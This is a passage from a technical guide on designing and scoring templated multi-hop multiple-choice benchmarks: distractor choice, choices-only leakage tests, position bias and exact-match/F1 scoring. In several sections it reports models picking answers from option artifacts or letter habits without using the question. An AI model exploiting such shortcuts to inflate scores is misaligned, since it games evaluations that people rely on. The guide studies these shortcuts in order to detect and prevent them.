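| Question and options only | 63.8–69.1 | 23.1–25.7 |
| Part of the graph, with the best search method | 82.5 | 59.6 |
| The correct path | 96.5–97.9 | 90.1–91.7 |

With codes and no graph, the models did no better than always choosing option B, which would score 26.0%. Jo and Choi attribute the high scores with real names mainly to memory. Some of the difference could also come from the names themselves, for example if the correct disease is much better known than the others, and codes would remove that clue too.

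The paper goes too far in calling the distractors provably wrong because they don't satisfy the intended chain. One question asks which disease the drug betaxolol can treat, but its chain goes from the drug to a protein, to a gene, and to a disease associated with that gene. A disease outside this chain could still be treatable with the drug. The manual review may have caught such cases, but the high scores when models are given the correct path don't show that it did, because the path leads the model to the intended answer even if another option is also right.

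### Distractors that are also true

The better a distractor fits the question, the more likely it is to be a correct answer. Welbl and colleagues found that 26 of the 100 WikiHop questions they examined had more than one plausible answer among the options. In 11 of these, one answer was broader than another. For example, a question about which administrative area contains West Suffolk offered both Suffolk and England.

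In *Generating Multiple-Choice Knowledge Questions with Interpretable Difficulty Estimation using Knowledge Graphs*, Şakiroğlu, Güvenir and Kaya (2026) show that automatic checks can miss a distractor that is also correct. They built 156 questions with distractors of the same type as the correct answer, and a language model checked whether each distractor might also be correct. About 38 people answered each question. On average, 34% got a question wrong, but 97.5% got one particular question wrong. That question had two valid answers, and people found the one marked wrong more convincing.

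A program can prevent many of these faults by excluding every member of the answer set A, computed on the largest graph available, and every place that contains the key or lies inside it. Error-specific distractors need one more check, because an error can lead to the right answer. If Petrell still lived in Lorvik, following "residence" would give the key. These checks can miss faults when the graph is incomplete, so the tally is useful here too. When several strong models choose the same "wrong" option, a person should check that question first.

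### How many options

Adding options makes blind guessing less successful, but the effect on a model with some relevant knowledge is less clear. *Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and R, 2026) points out that MMLU-Pro went from four options to ten but also made the questions harder, so nobody can tell how much of the fall in accuracy came from each change.

Khan and colleagues kept the questions the same and only added options. They tested Laya, a small network that sorts short texts into categories. If p is the share of correct answers with K options, their results roughly followed

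log(p/(1 − p)) = a − c log(K − 1),

where a depends on the questions and c was between 0.68 and 0.88. With c = 0.8, a model that is right 90% of the time with two options would be right 79% of the time with four and 61% with ten. The formula was accurate to about one point for up to 24 options on one set of categories, but was wrong by 5 to 11 points on a more mixed set of 35. The texts were synthetic and the task needed no multi-hop reasoning, so a builder should not rely on these exact figures.

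The same experiments suggest that one strong distractor matters more than several weak ones. Khan and colleagues tested each wrong option alone against the correct one. The strength of the most tempting option predicted the model's errors on the full question better than the number of options that beat the correct one did.

Results from larger models are mixed. In *SinhalaMMLU* (2025), all models improved on five-option exam questions when the team removed one wrong option at random. In *MORABLES* (2025), a test about the morals of fables, cutting eight options to five raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 71.7% to 73.1%, but a small change was to be expected because the team had removed options that the model never chose. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) compared 5 options with 11 and found a significant difference for every model on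 a set of simple reasoning tasks, but not for GPT-4o and the Llama models on mathematics problems.

People who write exams also struggle to find enough good distractors. *An investigation into the optimal number of distractors in single-best answer exams* found that, across 480 questions with four distractors each, an average of only 1.82 distractors per question attracted at least 5% of students. For a templated benchmark, three distractors that each represent a real error are a sensible choice. If the graph can't supply three, using fewer options for every question from that template is better than adding a city nobody would choose.

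### "None" and "I do not know"

An option such as "None of these" can test whether a model detects that the right answer is missing. It must be correct some of the time, or models and testers will learn to ignore it.

*MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) goes further and makes "I do not know" the only valid answer to every question. Each of its 700 multi-hop questions contains a false assumption. One asks which Iranian wrestler won the 125 kg freestyle gold medal at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. Those were the 2016 Games, and no Iranian won that event. The other options are three real Iranian wrestlers, including Hassan Yazdani, who won gold that year in the 74 kg class.

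Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose "I do not know" for 46% of the questions, and the other five models chose it for 5% to 29%. Four of the six did worse than random guessing, so the distractors were tempting. These were models from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The score is hard to interpret, though, because a model may choose "I do not know" without detecting the false assumption. Shafiei and colleagues therefore asked models that chose it whether the reason was uncertainty or an error in the question. The highest score on this second step was 0.26. An option reading "The question contains a false assumption" would separate these two reasons without a second step. The set also needs questions without false assumptions, since a model that always answers "I do not know" would score 100% on *MultiHoax*.

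Adding a "none of these" option also changes how models answer other questions. Eltahir and colleagues removed the correct answers from some QuALITY questions and told models that they could answer "none". In the pooled lists, where "none" was not a printed option, models still gave an answer to 17% to almost 100% of these questions. When "none of these" was printed among the options of each ordinary question, the range fell to 10% to 56%. But ten of the eleven models also became more likely to choose "none of these" when the correct answer was listed. A benchmark with a "none" option is therefore not directly comparable to one without it, even if everything else is the same.

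### Difficulty through similarity

A builder can make a question harder without changing its chain by choosing distractors that are easier to confuse with the correct answer. *Knowledge Questions from Knowledge Graphs* (2016) uses this as the basis for controlling difficulty.

Şakiroğlu and colleagues tested the idea against people's answers. They computed nine measures for each question, including how far the distractors were from the key in the graph and how similar they were to it. A model trained on all nine explained about half of the variation in error rates (R² = 0.52). The most useful measure compared how closely the distractors and the key matched the question in meaning. Leaving out the number of hops (one or two) did not make the predictions worse. The study had only 156 questions, about 31 of them for testing, so this is weak evidence that hops don't matter, but it does suggest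 that options can matter at least as much.

This is a problem for any benchmark that compares two-hop with three-hop questions. If the three-hop questions also have more confusing distractors, a lower score on them doesn't show that the third hop was hard. The builder should choose distractors by the same method for every chain length and check that their average similarity to the correct answer is about the same for each length.

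### When the key resembles every other option

Error-specific distractors have a weakness of their own. Each is a changed version of the key's chain, so the key may have more in common with the other options than they have with one another:

| Option | Film | Goes through the director | Last relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorvik | The Salt Road | Yes | Place of birth |
| Port Amsel | The Salt Road | No | Filming location |
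| Brenna | The Salt Road | Yes | Residence |
| Tesk | The Glass Year | Yes | Place of birth |

The most common entries in the columns are "The Salt Road", "Yes" and "Place of birth", and only Lorvik has all three. A model that recognised how the cities were connected could find the key by choosing the most typical option, without reading the question.

White and Zammarelli's *Convergence principles* (1981) reported an experiment supporting the idea that the options in some intelligence tests contain enough information to identify the answer. NCCPA's *Test WiseCluesHandout* (2021), a guide for people who write medical exam questions, warns that the correct option often contains the terms repeated most in the others. Neither source tested language models on templated multi-hop benchmarks, so the claim that models exploit this pattern there is an inference from how the options are built. The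 pattern should matter most when the options are long phrases or well-known entities. Four unfamiliar city names, for example, reveal little unless the prompt also supplies facts about them.

One way to avoid the pattern is to change the same part of the chain in every distractor, as HiddenPathQA does with its sentence answers. All the options then differ from one another to the same extent. Another is to use every combination of two changes. Suppose that Ivo Marsh, the director of The Glass Year, lives in a city called Olmen:

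| | Director's place of birth | Director's residence |
|---|---|---|
| The Salt Road | Lorvik | Brenna |
| The Glass Year | Tesk | Olmen |

The four cities can serve as the options for four different questions, with each city the correct answer to one of them. A model that sees only the options can't tell the questions apart, so it can't score above 25% on average. The drawback is that the options no longer include Port Amsel, which would detect a model skipping the director.

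## Testing whether the options give the answer away

A builder can foresee some ways the options reveal the key, such as when the key shares a feature with every distractor, but others are accidental. For example, many film directors live in a few large cities, so if one distractor is always the director's residence, a model could learn to rule out the best-known city. A tester can find such patterns by hiding the question and checking whether a model can still pick the key.

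### Three tests and what chance means

| Test | What the model gets | What a score above chance suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Choices-only prompt | The four cities | The options look different enough for a model to notice without training |
| Trained classifier | The four cities, after training on the options and keys of other items | The options follow a pattern that runs through the benchmark |
| No-passage test | The question and the four cities, without the passages | The model remembers the facts, or the question helps it rule out options |

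Only the first two tests isolate the options. The third is for benchmarks that supply passages, since in a benchmark without passages the question and options are the ordinary prompt.

If a prompt supplies invented facts, the tester should hide the question but leave the facts in. Without the facts, a model has no information about invented names like Lorvik or Tesk, so it will score about 25% even if the options are badly chosen.

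Chance is one divided by the number of options, averaged over the questions if that number varies. A score can be slightly above chance for a simple reason, such as a few correct answers being very common. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) measures this with a rule that picks whichever option was most often correct in training, which gets about 28% of the test questions right. The paper also pairs each question with the options from a different one. A model that relies on the question should then fall to chance. This usefully supplements the choices-only prompt because the model sees what looks like an ordinary item.

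A model can also beat chance by favouring one letter. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, works out what such a habit earns. If a model picks position j in a share qⱼ of its answers, and the key is there in a share gⱼ of the questions, the habit alone earns

H = Σⱼ qⱼgⱼ.

Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on legal questions it could not see. But it answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the questions, so it would have scored 28.7% from this habit alone. A templated benchmark can avoid this problem by putting the correct answer in each position equally often, which makes the expected score from any such habit exactly 25% with four options.

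Scores from benchmarks with different numbers of options need one more adjustment. Rearranging the earlier formula for guessing, with m as the total number of options, gives the share s of questions on which the model recognises the key:

s = (accuracy − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

*ArchitectureIQ* (2026) fitted the same relationship to ordinary questions with up to ten options and found a good fit for four models (R² of at least 0.94). The relationship is only a rough guide, because a model may rule out some options without recognising the correct one.

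### The first multi-hop results

Chen and Durrett ran the no-passage test on WikiHop in 2019. They trained a small network to score each option against the question without any of the documents, and it chose correctly 59.7% of the time. The three published systems they compared it with all read the documents, and scored between 56.0% and 64.8%. In one question, the model has to pick the employer of a person called Navarro, and the National Autonomous University of Mexico is the only organisation among the options, so a model can pick it without knowing anything about Navarro.

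HotpotQA has no options, so Chen and Durrett made a ten-option version by adding nine random entities from each question's documents. A model that didn't read the passages scored 68.0%, compared with 70.0% and 68.8% for two models that did. Chen and Durrett acknowledge that better distractors might have made a harder test. When they added more distractors of the same kind, every model's accuracy fell, but the no-passage model stayed close to the others, so the extra options made the test harder without making the passages more important.

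They also trained the better of the two reading models to find answers in the text and showed it the options only at test time. Its score on HotpotQA rose from 70.0% to 76.0%, which suggests that training on options had taught it to match them to questions instead of reading the text. On WikiHop the change made little difference (59.9%, compared with 61.3%).

Current models do well without passages too, partly because they have memorized more. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) reports that language models can answer 31% to 78% of the questions in current multi-hop benchmarks without retrieving documents. On the citation questions that Park and colleagues built, GPT-5.3 codex scored 48.6% without the papers and 82.5% when it could look them up.

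On the same questions, DeepSeek-chat scored 18.3% without the papers, below the 25% expected by chance. One distractor in each item was GPT-5.4's answer without reading any paper, so another model answering from memory may well have chosen it. A low no-passage score can therefore mean that a distractor is drawing models away from the correct answer, and testers should check which wrong options the models chose.

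### What models can do with the options alone

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed four language models a few worked examples, then gave them only the options from three general benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model beat a rule that always gives the most common answer. The largest margin was 33 points, on HellaSwag, where people had written the correct options and a model had written the wrong ones.

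The team then asked three of the models to judge each option separately. On two of the benchmarks, the models did worse than when they saw all the options together, so part of the clue came from comparing the options. A builder who checks distractors one at a time can miss such clues.

Prompting a model reveals only patterns it has already learned, whereas the classifier that Chandak and colleagues used can learn new ones. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on each benchmark's training items, or on half of the test items if there were no training items, then scored it on items it had not seen. Training made a large difference on MMLU-Pro, where the model had scored only 23% when prompted. The last column below gives s, calculated from their results.

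| Benchmark | Options | Chance (%) | Classifier (%) | Share recognised, s (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 25 | 93 | 91 |

When models are prompted with only the answer choices, they score lower on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, than on HellaSwag itself. But the trained classifier scored higher on GoldenSwag, at 93% compared with 87% on HellaSwag. A builder who had tested only by prompting would have thought that GoldenSwag's options were less likely to give away the answer.

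Chandak and colleagues treat the classifier's accuracy as a lower limit on the share of questions that a model can answer from the options alone, since a better classifier might answer more. But the accuracy includes lucky guesses, so for MMLU-Pro 34% is a fairer figure than 41%.

They also argue that options written by language models make the problem worse. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra distractors in MMLU-Pro, and the classifier reached 61% on an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a model. These benchmarks differ from MMLU in other ways, so the comparison is rough. Ovcharov made a closer comparison by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write new distractors for 113 existing legal questions. The model's own choices-only score rose from 27.4% to 38.1%, but with so few questions the difference could be chance. Still, it is easy to avoid writing distractors with a model that the benchmark will later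 test.

A trained classifier is a natural test for templated benchmarks, because one rule produces the distractors for thousands of items. The builder has to split those items carefully into training and test sets, so that the classifier can't score well just by remembering correct answers. Running it once with a random split and once with no cities shared between the two sets shows whether the problem is a few overused correct answers or the way the program picks distractors.

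### Whether models use the clue

A model that can pick Lorvik from the options alone may still work out the answer properly when it sees the question. To test this, in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) paired existing questions so that each question's correct answer was close in meaning to one of the other's wrong answers. They then gave both questions the same two options. In one pair, "the sun" was correct for one question and "the rain" for the other. A model that ignores the question can't average more than 50% on such pairs.

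The study found 820 suitable questions in six commonsense datasets and tested 12 models. A model that ranked high because of clues in the options should have ranked lower on the paired questions, but the rankings hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.88 or 0.91, depending on how many examples the prompt included.

This is good evidence that the clues did not decide the ranking of those models. It is weaker evidence about the scores themselves, because a clue that added ten points to every model's score would leave the order unchanged. Subtracting the choices-only score does not reliably correct for the clues. If a model scores 70% with the question and 40% without it, it may have used the question every time it was shown, so the 30-point difference does not measure its real ability. The paired design is a better check, and it takes little extra work with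 templates, since the program can ask about The Salt Road and The Glass Year with the same four cities as options.

Another objection is that picking the correct option without the question can take skill. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, with and without written reasoning. All of them scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw only the options, and in 25 when they also saw the question.

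The researchers then read 180 of the models' explanations for ARC. Some relied on superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Others recalled facts, eliminated false statements or guessed what the question had been. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it picked the right option and 9% of the time if it picked the wrong one.

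Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so the researchers treat these explanations as soft evidence, even though they passed three standard checks, including whether they mentioned planted clues. One example gives more direct evidence. The question, hidden from the model, asked what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "car engine" because the other options belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle instead.

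*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into an automatic test. Three models see only the options, choose an answer and guess the question. The program flags an item only if the majority answer is correct and the guessed question differs in meaning from the real one. On TruthfulQA, this cut the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. Removing the flagged items from 12 benchmarks did not change the ranking of ten models.

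BenchMarker relies on another model to judge whether two questions match. The best judge, GPT-5, agreed with human judgments on 82% of 271 items (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61). Lucky guesses are a bigger problem. If three models guess independently among four options, at least two will be right about 16% of the time, usually after inferring the wrong question. BenchMarker flagged 12% of MMLU items, which is no more than guessing could produce, so a flag on a single item is weak evidence of a fault.

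Guessing the question from the options is also a bigger problem in a templated multi-hop benchmark than in a science exam, where a model that infers a question about heat and answers it has shown that it knows some science. A model that sees Lorvik, Port Amsel and Brenna might recognise three places connected with Ana Petrell and choose her birthplace, since the benchmark often asks for birthplaces. It would have used a fact about Petrell without having to identify her as the film's director. And because every question from a template has nearly the same wording, a lenient judge might accept "Where was this film's director born?" as a match for the actual question. Builders of these benchmarks should count any reliable success without the question as a fault, and use the models' explanations to find the cause.

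### Items screened against one model

The obvious fix is to delete every item that a model can answer from the options alone. In August 2026, Ovcharov tested how well this works on 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exams for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw each set of options in eight random orders, without the question. It was right all eight times on 1,419 items. Blind guessing would produce fewer than one such item on average. Ovcharov removed the items that the model answered correctly at least five times, and a few with too many unreadable replies, which left 8,128.

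The table shows how models did on the remaining items, still without being given the question. Ovcharov tested two of these models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, in November.

| Model | Choices-only score (%) | Earned by position habit (%) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5 | 25.0 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3 | 25.3 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9 | 24.4 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0 | 23.8 | 8.1 |
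| Claude Haiku 4.5, used for screening | 20.4 | 24.7 | −4.3 |

Another 14 models had an excess of 3.1 points or less. Ovcharov had kept the items Haiku tended to get wrong, so Haiku's low score doesn't show that the screening worked. Models that share Haiku's preferences are also likely to do worse on those items, so screening with one model can distort a comparison between others.

The exam questions have been public since July 2024, so the strongest models could have memorised them. To check, Ovcharov hid one wrong option from each question and asked the models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases, but it was no better at choosing the correct answer on those questions than on the rest. This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, although the only model trained before the questions appeared was too weak to provide a conclusive test.

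Ovcharov replaced the distractors with correct answers to other questions, much as a templated benchmark uses Tesk as a wrong option. On a sample of 197 items, Sonnet's choices-only score fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, below the 25% expected by chance. Ovcharov considers the new set just as exploitable, because a model could learn to avoid the option that looks right. That seems too strong, since rejecting Sonnet's choice and guessing among the other three would score only about 28%. Still, the result shows that a builder should investigate scores below chance as well as above it.

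On the same test, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 22.8% on LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams. LEXam's options are references such as "i and iii" to statements printed in the question, and Ovcharov concludes that this format makes the benchmark immune. But the test hid those statements along with the rest of the question. If a builder moved the four cities into the text of the Salt Road question and offered "i" to "iv" as options, the choices-only score would drop to chance even though all the clues would remain. A fair test of this format would show the statements and hide only what the question asks about them.

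Ovcharov's legal options are often whole statements that a model can judge true or false on their own. A short name like "Lorvik" can't be judged that way, so it may give away less. The difference between models is still a reason for caution with any benchmark, because a screen can remove only the clues that the screening model can use.

### A testing procedure

1. Put the key in each position equally often. Calculate chance, and the score for always choosing the option that is most often correct elsewhere in the benchmark.
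2. Give the options without the question to at least three current models from different companies, including one of the strongest available. Ask for a best guess, allow written reasoning, and keep any invented facts in the prompt. On a sample of items, run every model four times with the key in a different position each time. If a model's choice has nothing to do with the content of the options, its four scores will average 25%. Sonnet's scores on 400 of the legal items ranged from 12.2% with the key at A to 65.0% with the key at D, but averaged 35.7%, so it had both a strong position habit and a real clue.
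3. Train a small classifier on the options alone, keeping all versions of a question family on the same side of the split.
4. If the benchmark supplies passages, test the question and options without them. Then ask the same questions without options. A model that can pick Lorvik but never produces it unprompted may be getting help from the options, although recognising a fact is also easier than recalling it.
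5. Group the results by template and type of distractor. For any group that differs clearly from chance, read a sample of the items and the models' explanations to find the cause.
6. Change the rule that produced the clue and regenerate every item it affects. Delete single items only when no rule explains the fault, and then only if several models answer them correctly in most option orders.
7. Repeat the tests with a strong model that took no part in the screening, and check the new distractors for correct answers. Repairs can add faults of their own: BenchMarker flagged 10% of MMLU items for having a distractor that was also correct, and 22% of items in MMLU-Pro, where a language model had added more options.

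The builder should publish each model's choices-only score beside its ordinary score, along with the number of options, the chance score and the score the model would get from its preference for certain answer positions alone. Other testers will also need the prompts, the exact model versions, the classifier's training split and the list of deleted items. Anyone who later adds a model to the comparison should run the choices-only test on it too.

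## Scoring answers by option letter, exact match, F1 and model matching

Once the options pass these tests, the tester can give a model the full question and score its reply. For the Salt Road question, that reply might be "A", "Lorvik", "(a) Lorvik" or three paragraphs that end in Lorvik. A program has to score each of these, and two reasonable programs can score the same reply differently.

### Reading the letter from a reply

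Most marking programs find the letter with a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. A simple pattern takes the first letter that stands alone. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test about cultural norms, uses this rule for one of its tasks, and *EffGen* (2026) takes the first letter when a final answer contains several. The rule works when the reply is only a letter, but it can fail on full sentences. If the correct option is A and a model replies, "A director can live anywhere, but she lives in Brenna, so the answer is C," the program reads the opening word as option A and marks the wrong answer correct.

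Taking the last letter has a similar problem. According to *ABCD* (2026), the marking code for MMLU-Pro searches for "answer is" followed by a letter. If that fails, it takes the last standalone letter from A to J, so it marks "It must be C, I think" as option I.

Asking for a fixed last line, such as "Answer: C", and reading only that line is safer, but some models don't follow this format. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how often its patterns found no answer on several multiple-choice benchmarks. On MMLU, the failure rate was 0.1% for Gemma-3 27B, 21.8% for Llama-3 3B and 94.1% for one model with 1.7 billion parameters. Smaller models don't always have higher failure rates. On MMLU-Pro, the rate was 47.4% for Llama-3 3B and 26.0% for the 1B version.

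### Unreadable replies

The tester has to decide how to score an unreadable reply. *ABCD* picks an option at random, so a model that never gives a readable answer has an expected score of 25% on four-option questions. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes unreadable replies from the score, along with refusals and blanks. It had only 71 of them among 102,048 replies, so the choice made little difference.

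It matters much more when there are many. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tested what models know about the language taught in early schooling. It used six patterns to find the option letter in multiple-choice replies, and a second model to read the replies that none of them matched. The table shows the effect on two models' scores for the 137 English questions. The last row is calculated from the paper's counts.

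| Treatment of unreadable replies | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 92.2% (95 of 103) | 53.6% (52 of 97) |
| Have a second model read them | 94.2% (129 of 137) | 48.9% (67 of 137) |
| Count them as wrong | 69.3% (95 of 137) | 38.0% (52 of 137) |

The gap between the models ranges from 31 to 45 points, although every row uses the same replies. All 34 of Sonnet's unreadable replies were correct, compared with 15 of Qwen's 40. Leaving these replies out therefore makes Qwen, the weaker model, look better than it is, and counting them as wrong lowers Sonnet's score because of its formatting.

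Having a second model read these replies is the best of the three treatments. The second model should name the option the tested model chose, without seeing the key. Lelièvre and colleagues instead ask it whether the reply indicates the correct letter, which makes it easier to read the key into a vague answer. Blanks, refusals and replies that remain unreadable should count as wrong, because the tested model was asked to choose and didn't, and the tester should report how many there were. Asking the tested model again may not help. In *ScopeBench*, 17 of 21 models had no unreadable replies, and repeating the question recovered none of the unreadable replies from the other four.

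### Option order

Placing the correct answer equally often under each letter stops a preference for one letter from raising the average score, but it doesn't show whether a model would give the same answer if the options were reordered.

The tester can ask each question four times, with the correct answer in a different position each time, as in the choices-only test, and score the results in two ways. Average accuracy is 25% both for a model that always answers A and for one that guesses at random. A stricter score counts a question only if the model is right in all four orders. A model that always answers A then scores 0%, and one that guesses independently at random is expected to score (1/4)⁴, or about 0.4%.

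The stricter score nearly eliminates credit for guessing, but it heavily penalizes occasional errors. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt passes all four only 81% of the time. The average is therefore a better main score, and the stricter one is a useful measure of consistency. If four runs are impractical, the tester can shuffle each question's options once, balance the positions of the correct answers, and give every model the same order. An option such as "None of these" should stay last, since it refers to the options above it.

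### Scoring by probability or by written option

With an open model, the tester can take the answer from the model's probabilities instead of a written reply. The program shows the model the question and options, looks up the probability of each option letter as the next token, and picks the letter with the highest. This always produces an answer, but it may not be the one the model would have written. A model that normally reasons first might give almost all its probability to a word like "The", leaving very little for the letters.

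Another method leaves the options out of the prompt and compares the probability of each option's full text. This is the product of the probabilities of the text's tokens, the pieces of words that a model produces one at a time, so long names are at a disadvantage. For example, if "Lorvik" has two tokens with a probability of 0.3 each, and "Port Amsel" has four with 0.5 each, Lorvik scores higher, with 0.09 against 0.0625. If the program averages over tokens to correct for length, Port Amsel scores higher instead. Neither rule is obviously right, and the method doesn't let the model write out its reasoning.

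*ABCD* asks for the text of the chosen option and looks for that text in the reply. Most models followed the expected format in over 95% of their replies. Matching the text avoids mistaking an ordinary "A" or "I" for a choice, and it also reveals contradictions such as "A. Brenna" when Brenna is option C. But names can be very similar. *EffGen* accepts short answers that differ from the reference by up to two characters. This allows for misspellings, but it would also accept "6th Earl" for "5th Earl" and 1986 for 1984.

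### Exact match and token F1

When the answer is a letter, exact match gives 1 for the right letter and 0 for any other. Its average is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly.

For answers in words, multi-hop benchmarks often borrow two scores from *SQuAD* (2016), a reading test whose answers are phrases from Wikipedia articles. Ho and colleagues use both for 2WikiMultiHopQA. A copy of the official script on Hugging Face first normalises the reply and the reference in the same way:

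1. Change everything to lower case.
2. Delete punctuation.
3. Remove the words "a", "an" and "the".
4. Remove extra spaces.

Exact match is 1 if the two results are identical and 0 otherwise. Token F1 counts the words they share, whatever their order. (A token here is a whole word.) If the reply has p words, the reference has r words and they share c, then

precision = c/p

recall = c/r

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2c/(p + r).

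If there are several references, the script keeps the best score for each question. It then averages over all the questions.

Benchmarks use F1 because two people can mark slightly different phrases as the same answer. In *SQuAD*, one person answered "monsoon trough" and another answered "movement of the monsoon trough", which gives an exact match of 0 but an F1 of 0.67. *SQuAD* also scored one person's answers against other people's on the test set, and reported 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. Most of the mismatches came from extra or missing words rather than real disagreement.

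The script shouldn't be used to score option letters, because step 3 deletes the letter A as an article. If the key is A and the model answers "A", both become empty. Exact match is then 1, as it would be for a blank reply, and F1 is 0 because there are no shared words. A model that answers every question correctly on a four-option test with balanced key positions would therefore score 100% on exact match and 75% on F1.

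### A wrong answer that beats a correct one

The earlier question about the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter, shows why F1 is a poor measure for this kind of benchmark. The chain goes through the 6th Earl to the 5th, so the reference answer is "John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter", which has six words after normalisation.

| Reply | Correct? | Words in reply | Shared words | Exact match | F1 |
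|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter | Yes | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1.00 |
| John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter | No, bridge entity | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0.83 |
| John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter | No, head entity | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0.83 |
| John Cecil, Fifth Earl of Exeter | Yes | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0.83 |
| His paternal grandfather was John Cecil, the 5th Earl of Exeter | Yes | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0.75 |

A model that stops after one hop gets an F1 of 0.83, and so does one that makes no hops and repeats the name in the question. The correct sentence gets 0.75, because its four extra words lower its precision to 0.6. Any pass mark low enough to accept the correct sentence also accepts both wrong earls. Exact match rejects the wrong earls, but also rejects two of the correct replies.

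The same thing happens if a tester uses F1 on the text of multiple-choice options. If the four options are different earls with the same name, a model that guesses blindly gets full credit a quarter of the time and 0.83 otherwise, for an average of 0.875. Models get the most credit for wrong answers when they pick distractors that resemble the key, though such distractors are otherwise a good choice. With options that share no words, like Lorvik and Tesk, F1 does no harm but adds no information beyond accuracy.

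### How the prompt changes F1

F1 also depends on how much a model writes. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* using LoCoMo, a set of questions about long personal conversations. They gave GPT-4o-mini the whole conversation each time and changed only the instructions for answering.

| Answering prompt | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
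| From the paper on a memory system called SimpleMem | 18.7 |
| From the LoCoMo paper | 36.1 |
| Asks for a terse answer | 52.9 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the whole 34-point difference to wordiness. Wordiness probably explains most of it, but the prompts could also have changed how often the model was right, and F1 can't separate the two effects. In their example, "Sweden" scores 1.00 and "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40. F1 also depends on how the text is normalised. The 0.40 comes from counting "the" as a word, while *SQuAD* normalisation removes articles and would give 0.50.

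Extra words lower F1 most when the correct answer is short. Answers in 2WikiMultiHopQA average 1.94 words. If a model gives a correct two-word answer in a sentence with six other words, its F1 is 2 × 2/(8 + 2) = 0.40. Two models that give the same answers can therefore get very different scores if one tends to put them in sentences. A tester using F1 should ask every model for the name alone and compare only scores that come from the same prompt and scoring script.

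### Aliases

Benchmarks usually make exact match less strict by listing every acceptable name. Wikidata stores alternative names for many entities, so the program can add them to the reference answers and keep the score of the best match. If "Lorvik" is also known as "Old Lorvik", both count as correct.

Some aliases are too broad. "John Cecil" is a natural short name for the 5th Earl, but it also fits the 6th and 7th. The program should reject any alias that could also refer to the head entity, a bridge entity or a distractor.

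The list of accepted answers will still miss some names. Lelièvre and colleagues noticed that many models gave the same "wrong" answer to some short-answer questions, and it turned out to be a valid synonym missing from the list. In their second round of expert review for Kiswahili, most edits added accepted answers. A person should look at any rejected answer that several models give, as with wrong options that several models choose.

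Another approach is to accept any reply that contains the reference. This correctly accepts the sentence about the 5th Earl, but it also accepts "either Lorvik or Tesk". *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared both rules with human marks on 141 answers from two models to questions from HotpotQA and two other datasets. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Accepting any answer that contained the reference reduced the rejections to 19 but let through two wrong answers.

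A benchmark builder can also convert free-text questions to multiple choice. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, did this for 11 questions where exact match could not distinguish a reworded correct answer from a wrong one. Every model's score without the policy text rose, by 0.3 to 4.8 points. The researchers say this could mean either that the models had known the answers but worded them differently, or that the options made the questions easier. They warn against comparing scores from before and after the change.

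### Dates and numbers

Dates need their own comparison. Suppose a templated question is "When was Petrell born?" and the key is "4 March 1950". Under the *SQuAD* rules, "March 4, 1950" gets an F1 of 1 but an exact match of 0. "1950-03-04" gets 0 on both, because deleting the hyphens turns it into 19500304. The wrong date "4 May 1950" gets an F1 of 0.67. The program should convert both dates to day, month and year, then compare only the parts the question requires.

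Deleting punctuation is even worse for numbers. It turns 3.5 into 35, so a reply that is wrong by a factor of ten gets an exact match of 1. It also removes minus signs. The TriviaQA script replaces punctuation with a space, so 3.5 becomes "3 5". "Port-Amsel" therefore matches "Port Amsel" under the TriviaQA rule, but not under the SQuAD rule, which turns it into "portamsel". A paper that reports exact match should publish its normalisation code.

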